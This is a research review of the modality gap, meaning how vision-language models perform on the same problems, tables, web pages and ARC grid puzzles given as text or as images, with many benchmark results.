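According to Sun and colleagues, van Sprang and colleagues found that font made no difference to whether models answered consistently across formats. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the fact that they measured accuracy rather than consistency. This difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement. Suppose a model scores 90% on text, and a new font reduces its score on images from 90% to 43%. The model can then give the same answer in both formats on at most 53% of the questions, so consistency has to fall too.

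Differences in fonts or question selection are a more likely explanation. If van Sprang and colleagues again counted only perfectly transcribed questions when they tested fonts, they excluded most of the questions on which a hard-to-read font would hurt performance.

### Correct reading and worse answers

In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) found a gap that short answers do not seem to explain. They gave each model the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 as the original text, as an image of the text, and as the model's own transcript of the image.

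| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 44.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 52.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

They split the modality gap into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

The first part of the gap is the loss from misreading, and the second is the loss from working with the image directly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap of 4.66 points is the sum of −0.87 and 5.53 points, so misreading explains none of it. The control works better here than in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because all four models scored about the same with the transcript as with the original text.

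Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the problem correctly in 92% of the cases in which it gave a wrong answer. This high percentage largely reflects how rarely the model misread problems, since it transcribed 97% of all problems correctly. It failed much more often when it did misread them, on 11 of 16 problems, compared with 133 of the 484 that it read correctly.

Lau and colleagues say that their checks ruled out response length as an explanation, which contradicts the diagnosis of Sun and colleagues. But the two teams may have measured different effects. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on the easy problems of GSM8K when they were shown as images, which it answered with almost no working. It lost 5 points on the harder problems of MATH-500, where every question came with an instruction to reason. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports similarly small losses of 2.2 and 1.1 points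 for the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL on 814 mathematics problems. Most of the 63-point loss therefore probably comes from missing reasoning steps in one set-up, but a gap of a few points can persist even when a model writes out its reasoning.

Larger and newer models also show the smaller gap. In *VisTIRA*, GPT-5 scored 79.9% on text and 73.9% on images of 5,000 problems. Lau and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA:

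| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

The smaller gap on MATH-500 may partly reflect how easy the set has become for these models.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that presenting questions as images leaves knowledge unaffected. In tasks that already included a picture, the benchmark replaced the typed question with an image of it. Ovis2.5-9B lost 15.7 points on knowledge tasks and 9.4 on reasoning, but only 1.0 on perception.

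Lau and colleagues propose a training method, TIGER, which collects problems that a model solves as text but fails as images, then trains the model on the images with a reward for correct final answers. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 70.9% to 82.4% on the images of MATH-500, above its original text score of 75.5%. But training on the same problems as text also raised its image score, to 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model improving at mathematics in general, so comparing its new image score with its old text score can't show that the gap between text and images closed. The advantage of training on images was clearer on MathVerse, a test with geometric diagrams, where the model reached 65.8% after training on images and 57.5% after training on text.

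Lau and colleagues also inserted the trained model's internal representations of the images into the original model. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost the original text score. This suggests that the original model could have used the content of the images if it had encoded them differently.

### Words replaced by pictures

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of what they mean, such as playing cards or a petrol tank, rather than images of the written words. They left the rest of each question as typed text. Their test has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

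Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter the questions. They kept a question only if the model answered the original correctly, failed when the chosen words were missing, and succeeded again when captions of the pictures replaced those words. The first condition favours text because it admits only questions that Gemini had already solved as text. When they repeated the filtering with GPT-5-mini, the ranking of nine models stayed the same. This supports the ranking more than the exact size of the gaps.

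All 42 models did worse with pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, with an average of 19.6. Two controls narrow down the cause:

- The researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size as the pictures. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text score, so the longer input did not cause the loss.
- They replaced each word with an image of the printed word. The gap was much smaller than with pictures, so most of the loss came from recognising what the pictures show.

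Pictures are also more ambiguous than words. In a check with four options per picture, two people identified the intended concept 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If their errors were independent across pictures, they would misidentify at least one picture in roughly a third of the questions. The surrounding sentence would often help clarify a picture, but some of the gap probably reflects missing information rather than a weakness of the models.

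Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5, which fits the idea that reasoning helps with images. But asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the gap. The gap widened by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed by about as much for the 8B version. Sun and colleagues recommend such prompts for image input, but these results suggest that prompts are a poor substitute for training, at least when the model also has to interpret pictures.

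A model with a large gap between text and image accuracy on one test does not necessarily have a large gap on another. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models on problems from four fields that have both a standard written notation and a standard visual one. Eight of these models also appear in *TokenSwap*. For these eight, accuracy on the two tests correlates strongly, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images, but the gaps correlate at −0.03. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only eight models, but it is evidence against the modality gap being a fixed trait of a model.

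### Passages that contradict a model's memory

The format of a text can also affect how much a model relies on it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) asked each of 13 models a question five times without a source and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then gave the model a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the text, and asked the question three more times. They counted the model as following the passage only if all three answers matched it.

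On ConflictQA, one of two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 32 percentage points more often when it was an image than when it was text (about 53% versus 21%, calculated from the published figures). GPT-5.4 followed images 11 points more often. For nine of the ten open models, the difference between formats was 9 points or less. The tenth, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, followed text 16 points more often.

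Lee and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words in both formats, so shortened reasoning is unlikely to explain the differences, unless a model reasoned without showing it. Misreading does not seem to explain them either. Three open models transcribed the passages almost perfectly, scoring 98.4 to 99.97 out of 100 for overlap with the original. One of them, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, still followed text 29 points more often than images on the other dataset, NQ-SWAP. But the transcription check did not include Claude or GPT-5.4, which had the clearest preference for images on ConflictQA.

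In another test, the models got two passages, one as text and one as an image, that supported different wrong answers. Which one they preferred often depended on the order. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last. Of the 13 models, 8 switched their overall preference with the order on ConflictQA, and 6 did on NQ-SWAP.

The way software prepares an image also matters. Lee and colleagues cut images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B into small views, as LLaVA does, without changing the model. On NQ-SWAP, the model's slight preference for passages shown as images became a strong preference for text, close to LLaVA's. Changing the colour of all the text or the background had little effect, but colouring only the words that contained the answer had a large effect.

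These findings complicate comparisons of accuracy on documents given as text and as screenshots. A model may score lower with a screenshot because it reads the page less well, or because it relies less on the page and more on its memory. If the page is wrong, relying on it less would raise the score.

### Rules learned from rows of shapes

*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of seeing and reasoning by adding help in stages. In its tasks, the model gets several rows of simple shapes with their answers and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new row. The rows are given either as names or as drawings, but the answers are always text. For example, if the rule is to pick the second of five shapes, the answer for "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart".

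Six open models attempted 38 such tasks. With 16 examples, they scored 12 to 29 points lower when the rows were presented as drawings. The gap was small on tasks about whether shapes match, but on many of these the models scored close to chance in both formats.

Xue and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five tasks with large gaps. They first told the models that the examples share a rule, without saying which. Next, they turned on the models' thinking mode, which allows long reasoning before the answer. Finally, they added the correct shape names next to each drawing. Each row of the table includes the help from the rows above it.

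| Help | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, image | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Hint that a rule exists | 84.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Thinking mode | 100% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| Shape names beside drawings | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.4 needed only the hint and more reasoning, which fits Sun and colleagues' diagnosis. For Qwen3.5, the same help left a gap of 33 points, which disappeared only when the model was given the names of the shapes. It could evidently apply the rules but not reliably identify the shapes in the drawings. The two models thus failed in similar ways for different reasons.

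A gap between shape names and drawings also remained when Xue and colleagues stated the rule outright and gave only one row of shapes, with thinking mode off. GPT-5.4 scored 100% with names and 81.0% with drawings, and Qwen3.5 scored 97.6% and 45.4%.

### Crossed equations

The position of each item matters even more in CrossMath, the test in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 250 puzzles is a grid in which arithmetic equations cross like the words of a crossword. Some numbers are missing, and the model has to list them from top to bottom and left to right. Each puzzle comes as an image, as a table in plain text, and as both together.

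To make the tables, Xu and colleagues cut each image into cells, arranged the cells in a numbered mosaic, had Qwen3-VL-Max read them, and checked the results by hand. The table and the image contain the same information, but the table already assigns every number to a row and column, which a model has to work out from the image.

Qwen3.5-Plus solved 92.8% of the puzzles completely from the table and 12.4% from the image. Exact match exaggerates the difference because it requires every number to be correct, but the model still got 97.3% of individual numbers right from the table and only 35.7% from the image. The score for individual numbers can also be too harsh, because it compares them by position, so a model that leaves one out can have all the later ones marked wrong.

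Xu and colleagues argue that misreading is not the main cause, because the models made few errors when asked to convert the images into tables. The models also did worse on numbers that take more steps to find, which Xu and colleagues think misreading could not explain. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy with images fell from 42.3% on numbers that take one step to 5.9% on those that take four or more.

The second argument is weak, because misreading errors would accumulate in the same way. A number that takes four steps depends on more cells, and an error in any of them carries through to the result. If a model got each step right 42% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four steps right about 3% of the time. The 42% is more informative, because one step requires only two known numbers and an operator, so the model was already failing before any long chain of reasoning began.

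Losing track of positions would explain why the models transcribed well but solved poorly. Removing the borders between cells hurt them more than changing the font, colours or background. *CrossWordBench* (2025), a test with ordinary crosswords, also found that VLMs that read the grid more accurately were much better at solving the puzzles. Shortened reasoning is a less likely cause here, because Xu and colleagues observed that small models often reasoned in circles until they ran out of space.

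Training narrowed the gap between images and text but did not close it. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on images of 5,000 other puzzles, first with worked solutions and then with rewards for correct numbers. The model then completely solved 50.4% of puzzles given as images, up from 3.2% before training. It also completely solved 76.4% of puzzles given as text, up from 44.0%, although the training had used only images.

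### Text and image together

In CrossMath, adding the image to the table made the results worse, even though a model could have used the image wherever the text was awkward. Qwen3.5-Plus solved 92.8% of the puzzles with the table alone and 74.8% with both. The best score with both formats was 79.6%, from Qwen3.6-Plus. The table contained everything these models needed, so the image must have interfered with their use of it.

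*MathSight* (2025) tests models on university mathematics problems with an original figure, a hand-drawn figure, a photograph or no figure. Strong models often did as well or better without the figure, and the kind of figure made no significant difference. *MathSight* concludes that the models rely mainly on text. But a figure adds little if the text is enough to solve the problem, so the result doesn't show how well the models would use a figure they needed.

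Adding an image to text does not always lower accuracy. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 97.0% with both the drawings and the shape names, slightly above its 94.6% with the names alone. The names appeared in a short list right after each drawing, so the model could solve the task without looking at the drawing. In CrossMath, by contrast, a model has to keep returning to the grid over many steps, so a misread image has more chances to cause an error.

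## Tables and web pages as structured text or as screenshots

Plain prose has a single order, which an image of it preserves. A table also has columns, and each way of writing it down records them differently. Here is a small table of temperatures in Markdown, a light notation for formatted text:

```
| Town | Jan | Jul |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | -4 | 18 |
| Rome | 8 | 26 |
```

In JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, it looks like this:

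```
[{"Town": "Oslo", "Jan": -4, "Jul": 18},
 {"Town": "Rome", "Jan": 8, "Jul": 26}]
```

And in HTML, the language of web pages:

```
<table>
<tr><th>Town</th><th>Jan</th><th>Jul</th></tr>
<tr><td>Oslo</td><td>-4</td><td>18</td></tr>
<tr><td>Rome</td><td>8</td><td>26</td></tr>
</table>
```

As an image, the table would be three rows of words and numbers lined up in columns, perhaps with ruled lines between them.

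In Markdown, vertical bars separate the cells, and a row of dashes marks the line above it as headers. The column names appear only once, so a reader has to count the bars and go back to the header to find out what 26 refers to. JSON puts the column name next to every value. HTML labels each cell as a header (`th`) or as data (`td`), and can also mark a cell that spans several rows or columns. Markdown has no way to mark such cells, so *LTEM* (2026) proposes an extension of it. If "Jan" and "Jul" stood under a shared heading, "Temperature", a Markdown table would have to repeat the word or leave it out. An image can show the shared heading, but the model has to work out from its position which columns it covers.

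The text versions also differ in length. Without line breaks, the Markdown table has 68 characters, the JSON version 79 and the HTML version 148. With 100 towns, they would have about 1,800, 4,000 and 4,400. JSON is then almost as long as HTML because it repeats the column names in every row. Longer text usually uses more tokens. *JTON* (2026) proposes a variant of JSON that names the columns once. The variant used 32% fewer tokens than compact JSON, and ten models understood it about as well.

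The number of tokens an image uses depends on how the model encodes it. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, the HTML, JSON and Markdown versions of a table together took 2,824 tokens on average. Adding the image brought the total to 14,431, so the image alone took about 11,600. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compressed each table image to 64 tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, this used 23% fewer tokens than Markdown on questions about long documents, and accuracy was 8.5 points higher. The method also had a separate step to identify the relevant tables, so the gain may not come from the images alone.

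### Accuracy by table format

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared formats in *TABVERSE*, using 700 questions about 629 tables. They wrote each table in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in science) and made an image from each version. The results table shows the share of exactly correct answers, with scores averaged across the three kinds of image.

| Model | HTML | LaTeX | Markdown | Image |
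|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.4% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4% | 51.3% | 53.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.3% | 49.0% | 48.6% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 47.1% | 47.3% | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 40.0% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 42.1% |

Most differences between the text formats are too small to matter. If switching formats changed 100 of the 700 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the two scores would have to differ by 20 questions, or 2.9 points, to be significant under McNemar's test. The two Gemma models clearly did worse with images, while Ministral did somewhat better with them.

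The image scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash should be read with extra caution because the choice of questions largely determined them. Ahsan and colleagues chose half of the questions because these two models mostly answered them correctly from images, and the other half because the models did not.

When transcribing the images made from HTML back into HTML, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for cell content, Gemma 3 27B 0.86 and Gemma 3 12B 0.79. The models that read less accurately also lost more when given images instead of text, so misreading probably explains much of Gemma's loss. This pattern does not extend to the weakest models. SmolVLM2-2.2B scored only 0.74 for cell content but did better with images than with text, perhaps because it scored so poorly on the text versions (16% to 22%).

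The check can also fail for reasons unrelated to reading. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.05 when transcribing the same images into HTML, but 0.94 when transcribing them into Markdown. Only 6% of its HTML tables were valid enough for a program to process.

Other comparisons also find small differences between text formats, often in favour of HTML. In *TeleTables*, Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with both JSON and Markdown, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did best with Markdown, at 80.2%. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on a large collection of documents, 7 of 11 agents gave more correct answers with HTML than with Markdown. Both papers suggest that these differences reflect the models' training data, which would fit Larkin and Simon's view that how easy a format is to use depends on the reader. Neither paper trains a model on a different mix of formats to test this.

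*TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON worked slightly better than Markdown and LaTeX, and suggests this is because JSON repeats the column names, which keeps each value close to its label in long tables. The results of *JTON* count against this as a general explanation, since the models it tested did no worse when the names appeared only once.

Evidence is mixed on whether tables work better as images or as text. In *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (2025), models did about 1% to 13% better with images on average, but they did as well or better with text on most of the datasets. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, compared seven pairs of models and found that the better choice depended on the size of the table and the complexity of the question. Choosing a format for each question improved performance by 10% on average over always supplying both.

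### Sensitivity to prompt formatting

Even the text around a table or question involves arbitrary choices, such as whether a prompt uses `Question:` or `QUESTION -`. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices affect accuracy. They varied details such as separators, capital letters and spacing to create different formats for the same task, then calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best of these formats minus the accuracy with the worst.

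With LLaMA-2-13B, the spread between formats reached 76 points in tests with a few solved examples before each question. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the problem. Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so comparing two models in a single format may favour one by accident.

The spread is the difference between the best and worst formats, so trying more formats can only increase it. A typical change of format affects performance much less, but a poorly chosen format could still create or hide a gap between text and images.

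Some later models are still sensitive to formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (another data notation) found that GPT-4 was less sensitive than GPT-3.5 but still affected.

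*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, using five sets of instructions on how to format the answer. Some models were much more sensitive to these instructions than others. Much of the variation in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could find an answer in the response. The same problem distorts some of Sun and colleagues' scores on typed questions.

The strongest models in *TABVERSE* were much less sensitive to table notation. Changing it shifted the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by less than a point, compared with 6 points for SmolVLM2-2.2B. However, the paper compared only three common notations and gave the models no solved examples, so its results do not rule out larger effects from unusual formats.

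### Agents that use a screenshot or an accessibility tree

A computer-using agent is a model that operates software step by step. At each step, it receives the current state of the screen and chooses an action, such as a click. It can receive the state as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, the structured list of elements that browsers and operating systems maintain for screen readers. For a page of invoices, part of the tree might look like this:

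```
[14] heading "Invoices"
[15] combobox "Currency", value "USD"
[16] button "Apply"
```

The tree is much shorter than the HTML of the same page. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. With these numbers, an agent can also press the button by naming element 16, whereas an agent with only a screenshot usually has to give the coordinates of a point on the button.

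In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 369 tasks in real desktop programs. The full accessibility tree could run to millions of tokens, so they removed most elements and kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the rest. They also tried Set-of-Marks, which draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and gave the agent a text list of the numbered elements. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

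| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Set-of-Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

OSWorld tested AI agents on computer tasks, giving them a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the elements on the screen. People unfamiliar with the software completed 72.4% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed more than twice as many tasks with the tree as with the screenshot, but the tree made little difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tree included the elements' positions, so an agent could copy the coordinates for a click instead of finding them in an image. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots to be the best input in the long run because many programs lack a usable tree.

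By 2026, some models did as well with screenshots. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,910 short tasks on web pages, such as setting two filters in a table of invoices and clicking "Apply". The agent got a screenshot in all three conditions in the table below. In the first, it also got the tree and chose elements by number. In the second, it got numbered marks on the screenshot instead of the tree. In the third, it got only the screenshot and had to give coordinates.

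| Model | With tree | With marks | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 mini's main problem seems to be aiming clicks, since it lost only 4.6 points when marks replaced the tree but another 29.6 when it had to give coordinates. Qwen3-VL-235B apparently relied on the tree's text to know what the elements were. It lost 22.6 points without the tree and only 3.9 more without the marks. These interpretations are approximate, because marks can also clutter a screenshot. GPT-5.4 did 6.8 points worse with marks than without them.

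The input also changes which model scores higher. GPT-5 mini scored slightly above GPT-5.4 with the tree and 35 points below it with the screenshot alone.

A smaller, more recent comparison in *EngiWorld* (2026) added the accessibility tree to screenshots on 100 tasks in professional engineering software. The addition raised Kimi K3's score, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's, which went from 29.8 to 29.1. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) likewise found no consistent benefit from combining screenshots with accessibility data in models small enough to run on a phone.

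### Accessibility trees and full HTML

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested whether the tree leaves out too much. Their agents attempted 330 office tasks on a web platform and always chose elements by number, so they acted on the page in the same way throughout. For GPT-5.1, the tree took about 6,700 tokens per step and the HTML about 56,700.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
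|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 46.4% | 27.6% | no image input |

The stronger models did better with HTML, and most of the weaker ones did worse. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that did not exist, which suggests it lost track in the longer input. The stronger models less often tried to click elements that were blocked by others when they had HTML. The HTML included style information about which elements lie on top of others. Enomoto and colleagues think the models used this information, but they did not test that by removing it.

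The tree and the HTML also differed in notation, with indentation in the tree and tags in the HTML. Enomoto and colleagues therefore tried other combinations of content and notation, and found that HTML still helped the stronger models. But with indentation instead of tags, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the HTML content fell from 56.7% to 48.2%, only 2.7 points above its score with the tree. For this model, the notation accounted for more of the advantage than the additional content did.

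### Missing, hidden and outdated elements

A screenshot and an accessibility tree of the same page do not contain the same information. Programs often draw charts, maps and games as a single picture, so the tree may have no entries for the objects in it. *Tactile* (2026) lists other cases in which an agent may need to look at the screen, such as remote desktops and buttons that consist only of an image. Flattening the tree into text can lose more information. In *A11y-Compressor* (2026), agents did much better with the flattened tree than with screenshots, but the text did not show which elements belonged to a dialog box in front and which lay behind it. An agent could try to click on something the dialog box blocked.

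Trees can also contain things that the screen does not show. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a human review of Android screens in which 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid counterpart on the screen. On 38 live websites, they found 225 elements whose text in the page's code differed from the text on the screen. Some were clocks or counters that had changed between capturing the code and taking the screenshot.

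Such disagreements matter because models often follow the structured text rather than the picture. Zhang and colleagues took 120 items from real web pages, such as a menu entry labelled "Reservations", and changed the label in the page's code but not in the screenshot. With the screenshot alone, GPT-5.4 read 93% of the labels correctly. When it also got the altered code, it gave the false label for 51% of the items it had read correctly. The figure was 75% for InternVL3-8B and 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The neutral prompts did not tell the models to prefer the screenshot. An agent that follows outdated code will act on a false description of the page. As in CrossMath, adding a second format can make a model's answers worse.

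A higher success rate with the tree can therefore have several causes. The tree may contain information that the screenshot lacks, such as the options in a closed menu, or it may present the same information in a form that is easier to use. It may also help only by making actions easier to carry out. The way a model acts can greatly affect its success rate on its own. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of tasks under normal conditions and 42% when it could use only the keyboard.

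The trees used in experiments may also be better than those agents find in practice. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives each element a stable identifier but acknowledges that real hospital and insurance systems seldom provide one. *ComponentBench* removes such identifiers from its pages. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses only screenshots in its main tests because trees are missing or incomplete in some programs.

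Success rates show which input works better for a particular agent on particular software. To show that a model understands pictures less well than text, an experiment would need a tree that lists exactly what is visible on the screen and agents that act in the same way with either input.

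## Abstract grid puzzles as number matrices or as pictures

The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consist entirely of coloured grids, so researchers can give a model the same puzzle as a picture or as a matrix of numbers. The two formats can contain exactly the same information, which is rarely true of a screenshot and an accessibility tree.

François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 to measure how well a solver picks up a new rule from a few examples. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and then a test grid that the solver has to change in the same way. Each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have almost from birth, such as what an object is, how to count, and basic geometry. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

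### One puzzle in two formats

In one simple puzzle of this kind, every grid is black, has five rows and four columns, and contains three short horizontal bars, one above another.

| | Top bar | Middle bar | Bottom bar | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red | grey | blue | only the grey bar remains |
| Example 2 | green | cyan | yellow | only the cyan bar remains |
| Test | orange | green | magenta | ? |

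Anyone who sees the pictures will quickly notice that the top and bottom bars disappear, so the answer to the test is a black grid with a green bar in the middle row.

In the number format, each colour has a code: 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 5 for grey, 6 for magenta, 7 for orange, 8 for cyan and 9 for brown. The three grids before the change look like this:

```
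Example 1      Example 2      Test
2 2 0 0        0 3 3 0        0 0 7 7
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 5 5 0        8 8 0 0        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1        0 4 4 0        6 6 0 0
```

After the change, only the 5s remain in Example 1 and only the 8s in Example 2. To find the same rule, a solver has to recognise that two neighbouring 5s form one object and that the other objects lie above and below it.

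Keeping the bar with the largest number also fits both examples, because 5 is larger than 1 and 2, and 8 is larger than 3 and 4. A solver could infer this rule from the numbers but not from the colours. On the test, this rule keeps the orange bar, which is the wrong answer.

### GPT-4V in 2023

ConceptARC has 480 easier puzzles in the same style, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) used another 48 very simple puzzles, three per concept. GPT-4 solved 69% of them from number matrices, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, solved 23% from pictures. People solved 95%.

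GPT-4V could not reliably convert a picture into numbers, so Mitchell and colleagues let it describe the answer in words. It sometimes mixed details from a solved example in the prompt into its answers. Without that example, it solved 25% of the puzzles, one more puzzle than with it. It solved only seven puzzles both ways, so its success on any one puzzle was partly luck.

*Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a later model that accepts both formats, did best with number matrices on 100 ARC puzzles and still had great difficulty with images.

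### Reasoning models on ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three models that reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each puzzle either as number matrices or as two pictures, one with all the examples and one with the test grid. In both versions, they had one attempt to state the rule and give the finished grid as numbers. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. The table shows the share of grids that were entirely correct.

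| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Image | Image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

At medium reasoning effort and without Python, accuracy was higher with number matrices than with pictures by 71.5 percentage points for o3, 61.8 for Gemini and 55.0 for Claude. o3 did slightly better with number matrices than people did with pictures on their first attempt. With three attempts, people solved 91% of the puzzles, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

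More reasoning helped o3 only with text, and access to Python helped it only with images. Python helped the other two models much less. The models often used image-processing code to work out the size of a grid, which they had trouble judging from the image alone, so part of the 29.2% reflects what the code could read from the pixels.

### Intended, unintended and incorrect rules

A correct grid doesn't show how a model found it, so Beger and colleagues also examined the rules that the models stated. They compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind and assigned it to one of three classes:

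- An intended rule uses the concept that the designers meant to test.
- An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else.
- An incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude found this rule from the number matrices. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule counted as unintended rather than incorrect because it fitted the examples, even though it gave the wrong answer on the test. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which counted as incorrect because it did not fit every example.

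A model can also reach the right answer using an unintended rule. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude instead listed the rarest numbers in ascending order and picked the second, which happened to be correct.

The next table shows each class as a share of all 480 puzzles for the runs with Python at medium effort, calculated from the published breakdown. The remaining rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

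| Model and format | Correct grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| o3, image | 29.2% | 40.0% | 18.5% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 21.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 5.8% | 23.5% | 5.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 14.6% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 6.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 68.8% |

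Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate competence with text and understate it with images. The results for o3 and Gemini support both claims if competence means finding the intended rule. With text, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. With images, o3's accuracy was 11 points lower than that share, and Gemini's was 18 points lower. Without Python, o3's gap with images grew to 24.8 points, as it stated the intended rule for 30.4% of the puzzles and solved 5.6%.

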